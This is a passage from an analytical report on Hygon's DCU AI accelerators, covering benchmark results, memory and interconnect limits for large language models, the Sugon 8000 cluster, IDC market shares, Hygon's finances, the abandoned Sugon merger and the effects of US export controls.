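A simulation of fixed size ran faster on two or four cards than on one, but slower on eight. Each step took about 177 milliseconds on one card, 122 on two, 94 on four and 188 on eight. When Fan and colleagues enlarged the simulation in proportion to the number of cards, four cards did 2.72 times as much work as one in the same time, and eight did only 2.84 times as much.

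Each server held four cards, so only the eight-card runs had to send data between servers. In the fixed-size test, the share of time spent in communication routines rose from 20% with two cards to 53% with eight. Some of that time was spent waiting for slower cards, and the measurements can't separate this waiting from network delays. No multi-card test was run on Nvidia hardware, so FBPIC might scale just as badly there.

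These results are a poor guide to how fast the cards would train AI models. FBPIC spends much of its time reading scattered data and adding the effects of many particles to the same grid points, while AI training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, usually in 16-bit or shorter formats. The cards can perform very differently on these two kinds of work.

Yang gave a closer comparison, though it comes from Hygon and doesn't identify the DCU model. A neural network for reconstructing X-ray images ran 12 training iterations per second on a DCU and 18 on an A100. The DCU was more than 90% busy and the A100 only 60%, so the A100 probably had more room to run faster.

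### Memory and links between cards

A language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) needs 140 GB of memory to store them at two bytes each. Two 64 GB DCUs hold only 128 GB, so the model needs at least three, which leaves 52 GB for everything else. Two Ascend 910s or two H800s could hold the same parameters.

The remaining 52 GB can fill up quickly. A model stores intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes or generates, to avoid recalculating them. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each stores 2,048 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, this takes about 0.33 MB per token, or 42 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens, so three DCUs could handle only one text of that length at a time. Models can run out of memory on Nvidia's hardware too, as a 70-billion-parameter model did on the Nvidia setups tested in *Bandwidth-Aware LLM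 Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026).

Memory bandwidth limits how fast the model can generate text, because the cards have to read all 140 GB of weights for each new token. That would take at least 39 milliseconds on four K100 AI cards at 896 GB/s each, and at least 19 on four BW1000s. The arithmetic for each token, roughly two operations per parameter, would take the four K100 AI cards under 0.2 milliseconds at their peak rate. A chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would therefore hardly help a single user. With many users, the cards can read the weights once for everyone, but each user's text takes up additional memory.

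The cards also have to exchange data. In one common method, each card holds a slice of every layer, and the cards combine their results twice per layer, or 160 times in an 80-layer model. In a model the size of Llama 3 70B, each exchange involves 8,192 numbers per token. For a prompt of 128,000 tokens, that adds up to at least 336 GB per card.

A PCIe 4.0 slot, the ordinary connection between a card and its server, carries about 32 GB/s in each direction and would need more than ten seconds to send that much. The H800's direct links carry 400 GB/s in both directions combined and could send it in under two seconds. The K100 AI's transfer speed would depend on whether it has direct links and how fast they are, but *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* lists its link speed as undisclosed.

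Training needs far more memory because the system must also store gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter, and running averages of them. A common method uses a total of 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters would therefore need 1,120 GB, which requires at least 18 DCUs. With four cards per server, it would need five servers, and much of the data would have to cross the network between them.

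### AI models on DCUs

Chen and colleagues measured a language model's speed on Hygon's K100 AI card. They built MetaInfer, a system in which an AI agent edits and tests the software that runs a model until the model works on new hardware, then looks for ways to make it faster. They used MetaInfer to adapt DeepSeek V4 Flash to the K100 AI. They started from a version of the SGLang serving software that the manufacturer had modified for the BW1000, another Hygon card, but this version needed more work for the K100 AI.

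With a context of 128,000 tokens and one user, the first version that worked correctly took 113 milliseconds to produce each token. The final version took 43 milliseconds, which is about 23 tokens per second. The wait for the first token fell from 187 to 140 seconds. That is still very slow for a chatbot but may be acceptable for jobs that run unattended. With eight simultaneous requests of 32,000 tokens each, the time per token fell from 196 to 109 milliseconds.

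These gains show how much the software was limiting the cards' performance, but not how a K100 AI compares with an Nvidia card. Chen and colleagues did not state how many DCUs they used. They also ran the model on Nvidia's A800, but published individual A800 results only for prompts of 1,000 or 2,000 tokens. The final DCU version answered 66% of questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 96% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without scores for the same model on Nvidia hardware, readers can't tell whether moving it to DCUs reduced its accuracy.

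The JuZhou Team trained an image generator entirely on DCUs. They used 224 K100 AI cards in 56 servers for the main stages and 160 cards for a final stage that made the model faster. Before that final stage, the base model scored 0.70 on GenEval, which tests how well images match their descriptions, compared with 0.55 for the much larger SDXL. The team ran that evaluation on Nvidia V100s.

A good score suggests that the DCUs can complete a long training run correctly. But the main part of the model has only 385 million parameters, so each card could hold a full copy. The cards had to combine their gradients over the network, but they didn't have to split the model between them, which a 70-billion-parameter model would require.

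There is less evidence for training language models. Yang said that the developers of an assistant for particle physicists, based on Meta's Llama 3, had moved its further training from A100s to K100 AI cards, but gave no training speeds. Few published measurements cover the training of a large language model across many DCUs, and the tests on smaller models and plasma can't replace them.

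## Hygon's place in China's AI computing

Hygon supplies only a small share of China's AI accelerators, but one of the country's largest computing clusters uses its cards. Its total sales are growing fast.

### Market shares in the first half of 2026

The best available count of accelerators shipped to Chinese data centres comes from a report by IDC, a market-research firm, that Reuters obtained. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the main figures for January to June. T-Head is Alibaba's chip-design unit, Kunlunxin is Baidu's, and Cambricon is an independent designer. IDC's unit counts for Nvidia and Huawei are public, and the other counts in the table are calculated from the market shares.

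| Supplier | Share | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| All others | 19% | about 380,000 |

If 678,000 units are 34% of the market, the whole market was about 2 million units, and Huawei's figures give nearly the same total. Hygon's 3% share would then be about 60,000 cards, or between 50,000 and 70,000 allowing for rounding.

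Hygon looks more important among makers of general-purpose chips. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary of the Reuters story, gives totals of 991,000 GPUs and 1.016 million more specialised accelerators. Excluding Nvidia's 678,000 leaves about 313,000 GPUs. Hygon made roughly a fifth of those, assuming IDC counts DCUs as GPUs.

Unit counts don't reflect differences in chip performance. The K100 and the K100 AI would each count as one, although the K100 AI has eight times the 16-bit rate. If all 60,000 Hygon cards were BW1000s, their combined memory bandwidth would match that of about 32,000 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia's share is hard to interpret for the same reason. IDC did not say which products the share covers, or whether they include the advanced B200 and B300, according to iFeng Tech's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026).

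Unit counts are also a poor measure of whose chips do the most demanding work. Li (2026) reported in the trade paper DIGITIMES that Chinese suppliers had passed half of China's AI chip market, while Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models.

### The Sugon 8000 cluster

Sugon, Hygon's largest shareholder, has built the biggest known installation of Hygon's chips. In April 2026 it announced that a cluster of 60,000 accelerators was running in Zhengzhou, Henan province. China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) described it as a cluster for "AI for science", in which models help researchers look for drugs or new materials. The cluster is part of the national supercomputing internet, a state-guided network that lets universities and companies use computers elsewhere in the country. The network then had more than 200,000 GPUs.

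On 10 July Sugon declared the machine complete at 100,000 cards, under the name Sugon 8000. Chen Xi (2026) reported in *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* that it is built on "Hygon and other" Chinese chips. The cluster handles number formats from 64-bit down to 8-bit integers, for scientific and industrial simulations as well as AI training and use. Sugon's own network, scaleFabric, connects the cards, which must constantly exchange results. The network uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server read another's memory without involving the other server's CPU.

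Sugon said it had tuned more than 300 applications for the machine and that over 70 of them had run on about 10,000 cards. Its examples include protein folding, a simulation of a trillion atoms and a model of turbulence with 100 trillion grid cells. By October, more than 20 applications had used the full system, according to Wang and Ma (2026) in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

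Almost all of this comes from Sugon, directly or through state media. Mao and Liang (2026), in *我国全国产十万卡AI超集群落成*, a report for the Xinhua news agency, named Sugon as their source for the launch. They also quoted Tan Guangming, a researcher who welcomed the project as a step towards routine deployment of such machines. Tan is hardly independent of Sugon, because he works at the Institute of Computing Technology, whose asset-management company was Sugon's controlling shareholder in 2022.

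The claim of heavy demand is even weaker. In a promotional column, *首周应用爆满，曙光8000跨过产业化门槛*, Bohu Finance (2026) wrote that the cluster was full within a week and processed up to 500,000 jobs in a day. On 100,000 cards, that is five jobs per card per day. Most of these could have been small jobs that didn't need a big cluster, and the column mentions jobs of many sizes.

Fan and colleagues ran their plasma simulation on BW1000 cards in the Sugon 8000, which independently confirms that the system exists and that researchers can use it. They used only a few cards, so the run did not test the machine at scale. If the cluster really holds 100,000 BW1000s, its theoretical peak at 64-bit precision is 3 exaflops, three times the exascale mark that worried American officials in 2019. It is unknown how much of that peak a real program can reach across the whole machine.

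### Fitting 100,000 cards into IDC's count

Sugon says the cluster has 100,000 cards at one site, which at first seems inconsistent with IDC's figure of about 60,000 Hygon cards shipped to all of China in six months.

Earlier deliveries probably explain most of the gap. Sugon had 60,000 cards running by 21 April, and a cluster takes time to install and test, so Hygon must have shipped many of those cards in 2025. Hygon could make large deliveries by then, since Yang's ocean model had used more than 26,200 DCUs by August 2025.

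The other 40,000 cards are harder to account for. If Hygon shipped them all in the first half of 2026, they made up 57% to 80% of its output, leaving only 10,000 to 30,000 cards for other customers. That is possible for a company whose largest shareholder builds supercomputers, but it would mean Hygon sold very few accelerators on the open market.

Sugon may also have installed fewer cards than the name suggests. Chen Xi and Xinhua both wrote of a finished 100,000-card cluster, while Wang and Ma called it "capable of supporting" more than 100,000, which could describe a network with room for that many cards but fewer installed. In July, the largest scale Sugon gave for its applications was 10,000 cards. The October claim about the "full system" didn't include a card count.

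IDC's method could also explain some of the difference, because IDC counts accelerators for AI in data centres and might leave out cards that Hygon sold for a scientific supercomputer. Market researchers differ on what to include. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that TrendForce, another research firm, expects China's shipments of high-end AI chips to reach 5 million in 2026, while IDC's first-half figure implies about 4 million for the year. Another company may also have supplied some of the accelerators, which were described as "Hygon and other" chips.

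### Cloud customers and model training

On 18 August 2026, the cloud provider UCloud put servers with Hygon's Tianxi series into its data-centre zone in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The launch is better evidence that unrelated companies want DCUs than Sugon's cluster, which provides little. Public cloud customers rent computing time, so developers can try a DCU without buying one. Yicai's *优刻得公有云正式上线海光天曦系列* (2026) reported that UCloud called this the first large-scale launch of the Tianxi series on a public cloud. TechNode's *UCloud brings Hygon's Tianxi AI accelerators to public cloud* (2026) covered the launch in English. Neither article gives the number of cards or how much customers use them.

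In October Hygon agreed with Hefei City Cloud, a data-centre company, to build a 10,000-card cluster of Hygon CPUs and DCUs in Hunan province. National Business Daily's *合肥城市云与海光信息签署战略合作协议* (2026) describes this as a strategic cooperation agreement, which does not mean that any chips have been delivered. A cluster of that size would use about a sixth of Hygon's shipments for the first half of 2026.

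Hygon also promotes its support for well-known language models. CFi.CN's *海光信息全栈AI算力爆发 DCU适配头部大模型* (2026), relaying brokerage research, lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Tencent's Hy4 among the models that engineers have adapted to DCUs. Adapting a model means getting the finished version to run on DCUs, though its developers may have trained it on different hardware.

None of these announcements names a large language model trained from scratch on DCUs. The best-documented training run is still that of the JuZhou image generator, a far smaller model.

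A shortage of cards doesn't explain this. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 trillion trillion operations. If 100,000 cards with the K100 AI's peak rate of 196 teraflops achieved 30% of that rate, they would finish in 12 days. At 5%, they would take about 11 weeks, which is still feasible. The difficulty is more likely to be the software, or keeping tens of thousands of cards working together for weeks. Somebody may also have trained such a model without publishing the details, as Chinese developers have commercial reasons to keep quiet about their hardware.

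### Revenue, profit and the stockpile

In the first nine months of 2026, Hygon's revenue rose 57.6% from a year earlier to 14.95 billion yuan, and its net profit rose 45% to 2.85 billion yuan. It spent 4.47 billion yuan, or 29.9% of revenue, on research and development. Its nine-month revenue already exceeded the 14.38 billion yuan that Hygon's *2025年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案年度评估报告暨2026年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案* (2026) reports for all of 2025.

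Profit grew more slowly than revenue mainly because of the cost of share awards to staff. Without that cost, net profit would have been 3.59 billion yuan, up 77%. Government subsidies that Hygon classes as non-recurring added 269 million yuan before tax, but the company does not depend on them.

These totals combine CPUs with DCUs, so they are a poor measure of Hygon's AI business. In the brokerage note *一季度预计高速增长，CPU+DCU 双轮驱动公司成长*, He Lichao (2026) gives a product mix of 99.92% "high-end processors", which includes both CPUs and DCUs, and 0.08% technical services. Another brokerage note, *业绩符合此前预告，CPU+DCU 双芯战略驱动高增* (2026), reports that Hygon's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, fell by 5.6 percentage points to 55.6% in the first quarter of 2026. The analysts attributed the fall to a larger share of DCUs, which have lower margins. CFi.CN relayed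 the same explanation for the first half. DCU sales are therefore probably growing faster than CPU sales, but neither source gives a figure for DCU sales.

Hygon's revenue for the first half was 9.1 billion yuan, which puts a rough limit on the average price of the cards IDC counted. At an average of 50,000 yuan, 60,000 cards would bring in 3 billion yuan, a third of the total. Even if Hygon had sold no CPUs, the average card could not have cost much more than 150,000 yuan, or about 180,000 yuan using the low end of IDC's range.

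Hygon's cash figures look worse than its profits. Its operations used 2.44 billion yuan in the nine months, compared with an inflow of about 2.25 billion a year earlier. The company says it deliberately bought more raw materials to secure supply and meet its sales plans, but its balance sheet only partly supports this explanation.

| Billion yuan | End of 2025 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
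| Inventory | 6.41 | 8.92 |
| Payments to suppliers in advance | 2.89 | 5.88 |
| Money owed by customers | 4.03 | 6.03 |
| Customers' payments in advance | 2.02 | 0.01 |

Inventory and advance payments to suppliers together absorbed 5.5 billion yuan. Customers also owed Hygon 2 billion yuan more than at the start of the year, and the balance of their advance payments had fallen from 2 billion yuan to almost nothing. Neither customer-related change has to do with stockpiling. In *Chart of the Day*, a Caixin Global article, Ge (2026) links the fall in customers' advance payments to Hygon having filled most of its order backlog.

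The build-up had begun by spring. *双芯驱动+生态共赢，25 年&26Q1 增长动能强劲* (2026), a brokerage note, puts inventory at 7.33 billion yuan and advance payments to suppliers at 3.44 billion at the end of March. Assuming the first quarter's gross margin, the September inventory would cover about ten months of sales at the third quarter's pace. A company might hold that much because it expects rapid growth, fears that supplies will stop, or is selling some products more slowly than planned. Doubling advance payments fits the first two reasons better, since a company with too much stock would normally cut its orders.

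Hygon hasn't said who received the money. In November, alongside a share buyback of at least 500 million yuan, it said that its supply chain was stable and that demand for both product lines was growing, according to Yicai. Its shares had fallen more than 40% from their July high. Ge attributes the drop to fears of an AI bubble, since Cambricon's shares had fallen by a similar amount despite strong profits.

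### The abandoned merger with Sugon

Hygon and Sugon nearly merged. In May 2025 they announced that Hygon would absorb Sugon, paying Sugon's shareholders entirely in new Hygon shares. TMTPOST's *China's Chip Industry Gets Its Defining Deal* called it a reverse merger, because Hygon would absorb the company that had nurtured it and was still its largest shareholder. The deal would have added Sugon's server, storage and network businesses to Hygon's chip business. Sugon would have contributed less in profits, because nearly half of its 2024 earnings came from government support and its stake in Hygon.

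The companies dropped the plan in December. Caixin Global's *Chinese Chip Heavyweight Abandons Acquisition of Server Firm* (2025) reports that the exchange filing listed major changes in market conditions and the complexity of the merger as the reasons. TrendForce's *China's US$16.4B Chip Megamerger Collapses* (2025) gives much the same account.

"Market conditions" may well mean share prices. In a deal paid in shares, the two companies agree how many Hygon shares to exchange for each Sugon share, and a large price change can make that ratio unattractive to one of them. Hygon's shares traded between 128 and 308 yuan in the year to February 2026, according to He Lichao. Neither company has confirmed this explanation.

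Hygon said that the decision would not seriously affect its cooperation with Sugon, and this has proved correct. Sugon announced the 60,000-card cluster just over four months later. In September 2025, Hygon also published Hygon System Link, a set of rules for fast connections between its CPUs and other companies' accelerators and devices, which lets it work with those companies without owning them.

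### Whether controls helped Chinese chipmakers

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has repeatedly argued that American export controls forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion Chinese AI-chip market to Huawei. IDC's figures partly support him. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, or about 530,000 units, while nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more. Huawei's shipments rose by at most about 270,000 units, roughly half of Nvidia's loss.

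Beijing has also contributed to Nvidia's decline. It promotes domestic chips and requires Chinese companies to obtain approval before importing even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow (Liu, 2026, *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*), so looser American controls would not necessarily have won the customers back. Huang also has an interest in selling more chips to China.

The counterargument to Huang is that Chinese firms still can't make enough good accelerators to fill the gap. Writing for the Global Times, a state newspaper with little reason to exaggerate these problems, Zhang reports that analysts warn of weaker top-end chips, less mature software and the cost of moving programs between suppliers. High-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and manufacturing capacity also limit how many chips Chinese companies can deliver, and American rules restrict their access to foreign foundries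 and memory. Zhang cites a Chinese think tank's estimate that China supplied 6% of the world's AI chips by value in the first half of 2026 but accounted for 20% to 30% of demand.

Hygon's sales growth partly fits Huang's argument. Hygon credits the AI boom and says that adoption of Chinese chips has shifted from policy-driven to market-driven. Developers who can't rely on getting Nvidia cards have more reason to adapt their programs to DCUs, and each program they adapt makes DCUs easier to sell. But an unknown and probably large part of Hygon's revenue comes from CPUs, which compete mainly with Intel's and AMD's server processors, not with Nvidia's accelerators. And even if all of the 60,000 accelerators had replaced Nvidia cards, they would account for only about 11% of Nvidia's lost shipments.

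Hygon's accounts give more support to the reply. The company has paid suppliers 5.9 billion yuan in advance and borrowed more while doing so, which suggests that chips or memory are hard to get. CFi.CN relayed a brokerage forecast that Hygon's profits will benefit once Chinese companies can make their own HBM, which suggests that memory is a significant cost today. Demand for Chinese accelerators is strong, and export controls have probably added to it. But Hygon's 3% share suggests that it has had trouble turning that demand into DCU sales, whether because it can't get enough chips made or because customers with a choice prefer Huawei's.
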